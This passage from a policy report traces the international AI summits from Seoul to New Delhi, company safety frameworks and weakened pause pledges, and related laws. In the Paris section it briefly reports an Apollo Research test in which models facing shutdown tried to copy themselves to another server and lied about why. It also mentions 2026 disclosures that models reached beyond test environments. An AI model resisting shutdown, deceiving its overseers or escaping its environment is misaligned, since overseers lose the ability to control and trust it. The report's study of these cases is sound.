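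A company's conduct is easier to judge when it has promised something specific. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released the weights of a new series of models without publishing an assessment against its framework. However, Meta had never promised to publish one.

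Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 caused the most public dispute. TIME reported that Google published no detailed information on the model's safety tests for over a month. That August, sixty British parliamentarians protested in a letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. Their complaint had merit, because the Seoul signatories had agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. Google could reply that the text sets no deadline for these reports, but a report published weeks after release is of little use to people who were already using the model.

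### Companies rewrite their promises

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and the researchers found that both had weakened some promises. xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to having outside specialists test its safeguards. In the final version of August, xAI said only that it "may" give outsiders access to fuller versions of its publications. It also dropped specific capability thresholds that Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded in cybersecurity tests.

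Google DeepMind's revision was more mixed. The company added harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) to the risks it tracks, but it dropped a numerical example, a doubling in the rate of AI progress, from its threshold for models that speed up AI research. It also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. If several companies do this, each can lower its standards because the others have.

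According to Stelling and colleagues, neither company clearly justified the weaker wording. Under the Seoul text, companies may change their approach but must explain why, so this omission was arguably itself a breach.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival and leave the world no safer. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could equally have made it in May 2024, when it signed the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for what competitors do. The new policy is hard to reconcile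 with the fourth paragraph of those commitments.

By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, among the nine companies in the index, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The grades are therefore the opinions of worried experts. The retreat from pause pledges is better established, since Anthropic announced its own and Stelling and colleagues documented it separately.

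Some of the same companies now favour a joint pause. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three would require companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under verifiable terms. None of them defined what would trigger the pause, which is close to the question that the ministers in Seoul had undertaken to answer by February 2025.

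### From pledges to law

Defenders of the voluntary approach can point to its influence on legislation. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a similar framework, follow it, and describe how they set and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable levels of risk.

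It is harder to say how much credit the summit deserves, because three leading companies had frameworks before it. But a rule that all large developers must publish one is easier to defend when twelve companies already do. California's legislators used this argument in SB 53. In a passage reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules, they found that major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice". They added that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently, and that reporting should therefore be mandatory.

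Critics can reply that the laws share much of the pledges' weakness. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company also has fewer commitments to violate if it promises less or has deleted its promise to pause. The EU code has stricter requirements for content. A company has to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral signed, so it may have to show regulators a kind of document that it promised the public in Seoul but has not published.

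Laws have changed what companies write. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Over the same period, four of the five weakened their promises to stop. The Seoul commitments have thus worked better as a draft for disclosure rules than as a restraint on development, and disclosure was easier for the companies.

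Governments still seek voluntary promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, all of which had already signed the Seoul commitments, signed a two-page White House accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". The accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The external auditor goes further than the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised only to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

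### The network of AI safety institutes

The Statement of Intent had a more direct result than the ministers' plan for thresholds. On 21 November 2024, in San Francisco, government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its mission statement, the network said it was building on the Seoul text (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Kenya joined without having signed the Statement of Intent, while Germany and Italy signed it but have no institute of their own in the network.

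Members have also jointly tested AI systems, starting with a single model in 2024 and moving on to agents in several languages in 2025. Agents carry out tasks with little supervision, and their behaviour is harder to measure than a chatbot's answers.

In December 2025 the network met in San Diego and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All ten members stayed, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) places the change in a wider trend that includes the renaming of Britain's own institute ten months earlier.

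The network's new name fits its work. In July 2026 the network met again in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice, described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose suitable tests, make results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities, so that a weak test does not make the model look harmless. Members also published their own advice. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems as well as the models inside them, and Canada's wrote about how much evaluators should disclose when details could help an attacker. France's advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test is meant to inform.

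Any common threshold would require shared methods of this kind, since two governments cannot apply the same limit if they measure capabilities differently. These methods do not settle how much capability is too much, a political decision that measurement bodies have no mandate to make. The network's next round of guidance will focus on agents.

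## The Paris summit of 2025 and the statement that the United States and United Kingdom did not sign

The third AI summit, co-chaired by France and India, met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised their safety frameworks by then, and ministers had hoped for proposals on shared risk thresholds. The summit's main themes were instead investment, culture, the environment and wider access to AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. It puts attendance at more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. Fifty-eight countries signed the closing statement. The United Kingdom refused because it wanted more about security in the text. The United States also did not sign, apparently because it disliked several parts of the text.

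### From safety to action

France had dropped the word "safety" from the title by July 2024, when Haddad (2024), who hosts the Washington AI Network's podcast, introduced Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for AI, as the leader of what the French were calling an AI Action Summit. Bouverot wanted a wider conversation than the one at Bletchley Park. She thought the 2023 summit had met at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, when talk of AI had drifted towards science fiction, and that there was no evidence yet that a system could escape human control. The Paris agenda did not mention that possibility. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

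Bouverot could fairly say that no AI system had escaped anyone's control by early 2025, but researchers had found warning signs. Two months before the summit, Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, had put leading models in a fictional scenario where they faced shutdown. Some tried to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied when the researchers asked why. Such a scenario is weak evidence about ordinary use, but the worry seemed more plausible after the companies disclosed in 2026 that models had reached beyond test environments.

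The programme's five workstreams were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. Public interest AI meant paying for things that companies have little commercial reason to build, such as datasets in languages that few developers serve. On governance, a group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months to look for points of consensus, according to its co-chairs Singh and Verdier in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

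The summit placed safety under the theme of trust, together with disinformation, ethics and discrimination. The organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* states that Bletchley Park had begun a scientific consensus and that the next step was to develop open technical tools and common standards. They promised results on cybersecurity and on serious risks from malicious use, and said the summit would take stock of the companies' voluntary commitments. But RUSI reports that the programme included no follow-up from the companies that had signed the commitments in Seoul, and according to CSIS no company with a safety framework presented it at the event.

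### The Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI

The summit's main text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The official French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), is a translation of the English one, which the Prime Minister of Canada also published. The signatories set out six priorities:

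- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
- helping innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration;
- shaping AI's effects on work and labour markets for the better;
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- reinforcing international cooperation on governance.

The signatories address safety directly in the fifth paragraph of the statement. They first write that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They then commend the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments from those meetings, a diplomatic term for acknowledging something without adding to it. Finally, they promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency, the subject of the Hiroshima Process reporting scheme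 that the OECD launched that same week. They never mention frontier models, weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control or the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

The signatories also favour "open AI models", which suits countries that cannot afford to build their own. Openness brings safety risks, which Bengio raised on a panel before the leaders met. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, he warned that criminals can also use open-source AI, though he conceded that people could spot problems more easily in China's DeepSeek than in ChatGPT. The signatories leave any limits on open models to each country's own rules.

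The French list of signatories names 58 countries, counting the Vatican, plus the European Union and the African Union's Commission, for a total of 60. Published counts vary, partly because an English release from the Élysée of the same date has 73 entries. The English list includes organisations such as UNESCO, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face, repeats Estonia and leaves out Cambodia.

China, India and Brazil signed the Paris statement, as did five of the seven G7 countries. It had about twice as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration, but six of the 28 countries that endorsed the declaration did not sign in Paris. Besides the United States and the United Kingdom, these were Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines, as Wildeford points out in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*.

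### The American refusal

On the second day, US Vice President J. D. Vance told delegates that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He said that American AI would remain the world's gold standard and the United States the partner of choice for other countries, and that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that AI had to stay free from ideological bias and censorship, and that it would make workers more productive and would not replace them.

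Part of his argument on regulation was that the people who call most aggressively for safety rules are very often incumbents, so governments should ask whether a rule serves the public or the company requesting it. He cited the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which he said burdens smaller firms with endless compliance costs. His argument is a good reason to look closely at who wrote a proposal, but it has no bearing on whether the risk is real. Legislators can also confine a rule to large developers, as California's did in SB 53.

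Vance also warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, and advised other countries not to partner with authoritarian regimes on technology. Near the end, he said that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters". He left before the next speech, by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission.

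Vance did not mention the Statement, and the US government declined to explain why it refused to sign, as the Law Gazette noted. LBC, a British broadcaster, relayed reports that the Americans had concerns about the words "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable". CSIS mentions reported objections to the emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment. If these reports are right, the dispute was mostly over wording, because the Statement is not binding and does not call for any particular new regulation. The US and French governments were closer on economic policy than the refusal suggests. Macron also wanted fast investment, and Vance's wish for a "level playing field" between large and small developers resembles the signatories' priority of avoiding market concentration.

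### The British refusal

The British government did give reasons. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a spokesperson says that the government agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" or on "harder questions around national security". In March the technology minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that Britain had worked hard on the wording but had been unable to agree on every part. She also listed other Paris agreements that Britain signed, on sustainability, cybersecurity and the workforce (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). In July another minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the February explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

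The complaint about security was accurate. In a footnote, the signatories had limited the Statement to civil uses of AI, and they did not mention criminals or hostile states using civil models to make weapons. The complaint about clarity is less convincing, because Britain had accepted similarly loose wording at Bletchley Park. None of the official explanations identified a clause that Britain could not accept. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

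Many observers suspected that Britain was following Washington. Downing Street denied this and said the decision concerned "our own national interest". UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly as a sign that its members could keep working closely with American partners. It also questioned how to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's growing need for energy. Three days after the summit, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which gave some support to its account. But Britain had started the summit series, and Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought its refusal to sign the third declaration put its credibility on safe AI at risk.

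### The initiatives and the money

The Statement names nine founding members of a platform and incubator for public interest AI: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Current AI is the foundation set up for this purpose. The BBC reported a $400 million partnership between several countries for projects in areas such as healthcare. Before the summit, Bouverot described a plan in which partner governments would provide half of the foundation's money, companies a quarter and philanthropists a quarter. The foundation would support public datasets, smaller models that need less computing power, and training for people outside the few countries that dominate AI.

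According to UNEP, France, the UN Environment Programme and the UN's International Telecommunication Union led a new Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI. Among other things, the organisers wanted a standard way to measure AI's environmental effects. Researchers struggle to calculate these because developers often do not disclose how long they trained a model, and data centre operators do not publish how much energy their chips use. The International Energy Agency said it would open an observatory on AI's electricity needs on 10 April 2025, Climate Action reported. Müller and Spielkamp run AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they were wary of the summit's billion-dollar promises but thought that the debate on AI's sustainability had entered international politics to stay.

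The signatories recognised a need for a network of observatories to track AI's effects on workplaces, training and education, but they named no members, budget or starting date. Speakers at the summit disagreed about AI's effect on jobs. Christy Hoffman, general secretary of the union federation UNI Global Union, said that by even modest projections AI would probably displace many millions of workers within five years. Vance said that AI would "never replace human beings".

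On the eve of the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure in France. European companies and investors then pledged €150 billion, and the European Commission added €50 billion, according to CSIS. The $400 million for public interest AI is less than half of one per cent of the French figure. This comparison gives only a rough idea of how little of the money followed the Statement's priorities, since data centres are expected to pay for themselves and datasets in neglected languages are not.

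By 2026 these projects were hard to judge, because the signatories had set no targets or reporting dates for them and investors had spread their pledges over several years. An independent UN scientific panel on AI, which the signatories had merely reaffirmed, was set up. French officials also gave more attention to children, whose protection Macron had included in his account of a European model for AI. In an October 2025 interview with Context, *Act now to shield children from AI, says French envoy*, Bouverot warned that AI could quickly worsen the harm social media does to children.

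### Complaints from several sides

Bengio wrote after the summit that the major risks of AI were close enough that leaders should take them much more seriously, and that the summit had "missed this opportunity" (Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025)). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called it a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next summit to concentrate on keeping democracies in the lead, on the risks of AI and on the economic changes it would bring. The first was close to Vance's position, and the organisers had at least put the third on the programme, so his criticism was not only about neglected safety.

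Others blamed the host's commercial interests. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accuses Macron of turning a safety summit into a showcase for French companies, above all Mistral. The accusation has some support, since he closed the first day by promoting France's nuclear power to builders of data centres with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". Sam Altman of OpenAI noticed a "very different energy" from the earlier summits, and OpenAI executives told Axios that in private meetings government leaders cared more about getting data centres built than about safety.

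By contrast, the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, praised Vance for rejecting European regulation as risk-averse and hostile to free speech (R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*). Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce welcomed a move away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. Their objections apply more to the EU's laws than to the Statement, which focuses more on helping innovation than on restraining it.

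A third group was glad that the summit had played down extreme risks but still thought it had failed. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed this change but wanted more progress on shared rules. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the United States and the United Kingdom should have signed the Statement precisely because it pushed speculative dangers aside.

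Bouverot defended the summit by saying that no summit can solve everything, that this one would work from whatever scientific consensus existed, and that AI companies had already made many commitments. Her appeal to consensus was somewhat persuasive, because the experts behind the International AI Safety Report disagreed about how soon the severe risks might arrive. Her point about existing commitments was weaker, because by The Midas Project's count most of the companies had not fully met the ones they made in Seoul. The summit could have asked them to account for this without seeking new promises.

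Macron answered the Americans by defending regulation, saying that "we need these rules for AI to move forward". According to the German broadcaster DW, he also told the summit, after Vance had left, that he favoured cutting red tape.

Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies. The Statement's last paragraph listed several forthcoming AI meetings, in Rwanda, Thailand and elsewhere, but did not mention another summit in the series, though India later hosted one.

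## The New Delhi summit of 2026 and its declaration on access and development

India hosted the fourth AI summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the first in the series held in a developing country. Its declaration is mostly about how more countries can obtain and use AI, and does not contain the word "safety". Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, including the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier.

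### Organisation and scale

The organisers chose "impact" as the summit's single theme and divided the programme into three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "chakras", each with its own working group. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, puts attendance at about 600,000, while *The Big Picture* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, gives more than 500,000. Bletchley Park had about 150 participants, but the comparison means little because New Delhi also held a public exhibition with over 300 exhibitors. In *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, published in Fortune, Nolan (2026) wrote that the event often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

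About 118 countries took part, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*. Prime Minister Narendra Modi received the leaders of Brazil, France, Spain and several smaller countries. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* also lists the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the chief executives of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. Few Chinese participants came, because the dates overlapped with the Chinese New Year. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation, and Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy led the British one.

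### The seven pillars

The declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has a preamble, a short passage on each of the seven chakras, or pillars, and a conclusion. In most of these passages, the governments describe a benefit of AI and then "take note of" a voluntary initiative, without committing to anything.

The first pillar is democratising AI resources. The governments say that using AI requires digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity, and recognise the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to obtain. They take note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The second pillar is economic growth and social good. The governments expect "wide-scale adoption" of AI to drive development and favour open-source applications "where appropriate". This pillar's initiative is the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses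 of AI.

"Secure and Trusted AI", the third pillar, is the only one that deals with the dangers of AI systems. The governments write that a deeper understanding of the "potential security aspects" remains important. They recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". They don't say whom or what they want to secure AI against, and they don't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a shared platform of tools and benchmarks.

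The fourth pillar, science, is about removing barriers to research infrastructure, and comes with a network of scientific institutions that will pool their AI research capabilities. Under the fifth, access for social empowerment, the governments take note of a platform for exchanging knowledge about how to bring AI to all sections of society. The sixth, human capital, covers the training of workers and officials and public understanding of AI, and comes with principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development. The governments want to prepare people for an "AI driven economy" but do not mention possible job losses from AI.

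In the seventh pillar, on resilience, innovation and efficiency, the governments acknowledge AI's growing demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources. They go slightly further here than elsewhere by recognising that voluntary principles on efficient AI "would guide us".

Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in the four summits' main texts and found 15 at Bletchley Park, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The New Delhi text also does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "rights". Nolan says the governments wanted ethical safeguards and transparency, but neither term appears in the text.

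While preparing the summit, the organisers had a working group titled "Safe and Trusted AI", which proposed an AI Safety Commons for testing and evaluating systems in developing countries. The governments' "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Trusted AI Commons" look like the same items without the words "safe" and "safety".

### How many endorsed it

Reports give different numbers of endorsers because countries kept joining after the Indian government released the text on 21 February, and because some writers counted organisations as countries. Two endorsers, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD, a UN agency), are organisations.

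| Date | Total | Countries | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2026 | 88 | 86 | |
| Soon afterwards | 89 | 87 | Bangladesh |
| 24 February 2026 | 91 | 89 | Costa Rica, Guatemala |
| Current official list | 92 | 90 | Colombia |

The first row comes from the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The second comes from the list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The third comes from IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), and the last from the ministry's list. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives "89 countries and the EU", which matches the third row if IFAD is added. One essay in the Carnegie India collection gives 92 countries plus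 the EU and IFAD, which counts the two organisations twice.

The final number of signatories is well above the 60 in Paris. All the G7 countries, China and Russia endorsed the text. Of the six countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign in Paris, only Turkey is missing from the New Delhi list.

### The voluntary initiatives

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a voluntary, non-binding framework for promoting access to "foundational AI resources", which in practice means computing power, data, models and skilled people. It leaves national laws unchanged. The Asia Group describes it as committing nations to expand affordable access, which is too strong. According to Singh and colleagues, 25 countries and organisations had endorsed the Charter by April 2026, so most governments that took note of it did not endorse it.

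Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who chaired the working group behind the Charter, discussed it with Nidhi Singh in the podcast *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026). More than 30 countries took part in the group. Its members worried that a few countries held most of the computing power, that good data was hard to get and that they would come to depend on foreign platforms. The group also produced MAITRI, a platform meant to connect governments and researchers to existing resources so that each country need not start from scratch. In May 2026 Garg said that the main work was still to come.

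The Global AI Impact Commons is further along. Contributors use a standard format to describe AI projects that have already brought measurable benefits. Each entry covers the project's results, its partners and the money, staff and technology it needed, so that officials in other countries can judge whether it would work there. One entry describes Adalat AI, a system that Indian courts use. It needs modest resources and suits countries that share India's common-law tradition. Courts in Africa are now piloting it.

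Singh and colleagues warn that the collection will become an unreliable archive without continuous curation, a permanent institution and stable funding. They also suggest adding projects that failed. This is good advice, because officials cannot learn from a library of successes how often similar projects fail. Their overall view of the Commons is favourable, but Carnegie India helped to build it.

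Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) are more critical in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*. They argue that a true commons needs rules that give its contributors a say and return some of the value to them. Without such rules, they fear, small countries will supply data and testing grounds that large AI companies use for free.

The Trusted AI Commons has the closest connection to safety. Participants share technical tools, benchmarks and good practice, which anyone can adapt. This could help a country that has no AI safety institute and cannot afford to develop its own tests. But it gives that country no right to examine a company's model, so it would be most useful for models with public weights. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of the summit's documents, includes a framework for the commons and a separate guidance note on AI governance.

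As of late 2026, there appears to be no independent evidence of results from the Charter or either commons. The summit series has few means of producing such evidence. In a July 2026 update of their proposals for the series, Velasco and colleagues found that it still relied on informal arrangements, such as an ad hoc secretariat, and argued that this limits its long-term effect on policy.

### What the companies promised

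Thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Indian firms such as Sarvam AI. They made two promises:

- to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, as evidence on jobs, skills and productivity;
- to strengthen the testing of their systems across languages and cultures, especially underrepresented ones.

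Neither promise deals with severe risk, although Nolan calls them "a pair of safety commitments". Neither could oblige a company to hold back a model, whereas the Seoul commitments could in principle. Under the first promise, the companies should publish their findings by the next summit, which in late 2026 was about half a year away. The Asia Group expects them to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima Process reporting framework.

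The second promise addresses a weakness in current testing. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcomed it as a "massive step forward" and explained why translating English tests is not enough. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West, so a translated Western health test may omit questions that Indian patients would ask. The paper also cites a Microsoft Research survey of existing tests, which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. A company can still keep its promise with poor tests, because the text allows "flexibility" in tools and methods. Bhatia and colleagues therefore want companies to publish their results regularly and let independent researchers run their own tests.

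### Why the United States and Britain endorsed the text

The United States endorsed the declaration without softening its policy. Kratsios told the summit on 20 February, the day before the Indian government released the declaration, that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He also recalled with approval that Vice President Vance had tried in Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that he called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity", so he was objecting to international control, not to all rules.

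The text had moved towards the American position. In Paris, US officials reportedly disliked the words "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable". The New Delhi text omits the last three and uses "open" only in "open-source", qualified by "where appropriate". The governments promise to respect "national sovereignty", and the passage on security puts voluntary industry measures ahead of policy frameworks. MeriTalk, a news site on US government technology, also saw the text as aligned with the administration's views, including Kratsios's preference for regulating AI sector by sector.

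The United States also had commercial and diplomatic reasons to support its host. In his speech, Kratsios offered other countries American technology as the basis of their own AI systems, and "wide-scale adoption" benefits a country that sells so much AI. On 20 February India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductors and critical minerals that aims to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains. These facts do not prove that the two governments traded one decision for the other, but they make an American refusal to endorse the declaration hard to imagine.

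Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi declaration is harder to reconcile with its stated reasons for rejecting the Paris text in 2025. The government, as Twycross confirmed, had found the Paris text unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. The New Delhi text is no clearer on global governance, and its one passage on security is vague. If those had been Britain's only reasons in 2025, it should have refused again.

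Other motives better explain Britain's support. The UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026), a press release from the opening of the summit, puts growth, jobs and better public services first, and the declaration covers similar subjects. The emphasis on security also matched the new name of Britain's own institute, and with the United States supporting the declaration, Britain no longer had to choose between Washington and the rest of the G7. But Lammy had told Eastern Eye, a British Asian newspaper, that he also hoped for "robust and fair safety standards that protect us all", and the declaration contains no standards.

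### The investment pledges

Companies announced far larger sums in New Delhi than governments did, and none of the money depended on the declaration. Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology in India over the next two years. Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with 88 Nations & Organisations* (2026) reports a higher total, with over $250 billion for infrastructure and $20 billion for deep tech.

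The largest pledges cover much longer periods. Reliance Industries promised $110 billion over seven years and the Adani Group $100 billion by 2035. If both companies spread their spending evenly, only a little over $50 billion of that $210 billion would arrive in the first two years. According to The Asia Group, Microsoft repeated an earlier $50 billion commitment, which covers developing countries generally, and Google restated its plan for a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam.

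At the summit, Guterres called for a global AI fund of $3 billion, about 1.5 per cent of Vaishnaw's figure. The fund could have helped countries without conglomerates like Reliance or Adani, whereas the private money will mostly pay for data centres in one country.

The pledges may also conflict with the seventh pillar. Singh and colleagues expect India's data centre capacity to grow from about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 gigawatts by 2030, and the centres' yearly water use to more than double, to 358 billion litres. Most existing centres are in water-stressed cities. India has endorsed the principles on efficient AI, but a company can build a data centre there without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment, and the government's 2023 efficiency guidelines carry no penalties.

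### Praise, criticism and the organisers' case

Admirers of the summit mostly praise the change in who set the agenda. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, argues that earlier high-level meetings had marginalised those countries' priorities and that New Delhi showed how to put them at the centre. Casovan (2026), in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, heard more talk of cooperation and shared tools than she had expected, and the subject of language came up in almost every session she attended. The National (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, pointed to partnerships made alongside the summit, such as one between the Emirati company G42 and the American firm Credo AI to design ways to monitor risk.

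Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it had reached the official outcome. This fairly describes the declaration, although the organisers published a separate document on AI and child safety. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, was glad that companies had made any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

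On accountability, DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) finds no concrete mechanism for dealing with bias, abusive surveillance or lost jobs, and too little room for civil society and workers' organisations. It also criticises the governments for ignoring the UN's new scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance. Critics of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit had complained that frontier risk crowded out present harms such as these. The governments in New Delhi dropped frontier risk from their text but did very little more to address those harms. The commentary concedes that no earlier summit was set up to produce binding standards either.

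The organisers see access as the main question. Two officials of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, argued that wider access to computing power and data would turn developing countries from "AI takers" into "AI makers" (The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* (2026)). But in his opening speech, Vaishnaw also said that countries must find "collective solutions" to AI's risks once they have harnessed its benefits.

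There is a good case for this order of priorities in a country where AI cannot yet help a nurse or a farmer in their own language. The case is weaker for dangers that cross borders, since a cyberattack can reach a hospital whether or not its country builds AI. The declaration also contains little of substance on access. The United States and China control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, as Nolan points out. Both endorsed the declaration without promising in it to share any of that capacity.

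## The planned Geneva summit of 2027 and the United Nations dialogue on AI

Switzerland will host the fifth AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, sixteen months after the New Delhi summit. Swiss officials want it to create stable arrangements for talks on AI governance, which the summit series has never had. Since July 2026 the United Nations has held its own meeting on AI governance, open to all 193 member states. Governments therefore have to decide what the summits can do that the UN cannot.

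### How Switzerland became the host

President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 that Switzerland was ready to host the next summit, as Swissinfo (2026) reported. He added that Switzerland would work with the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028.

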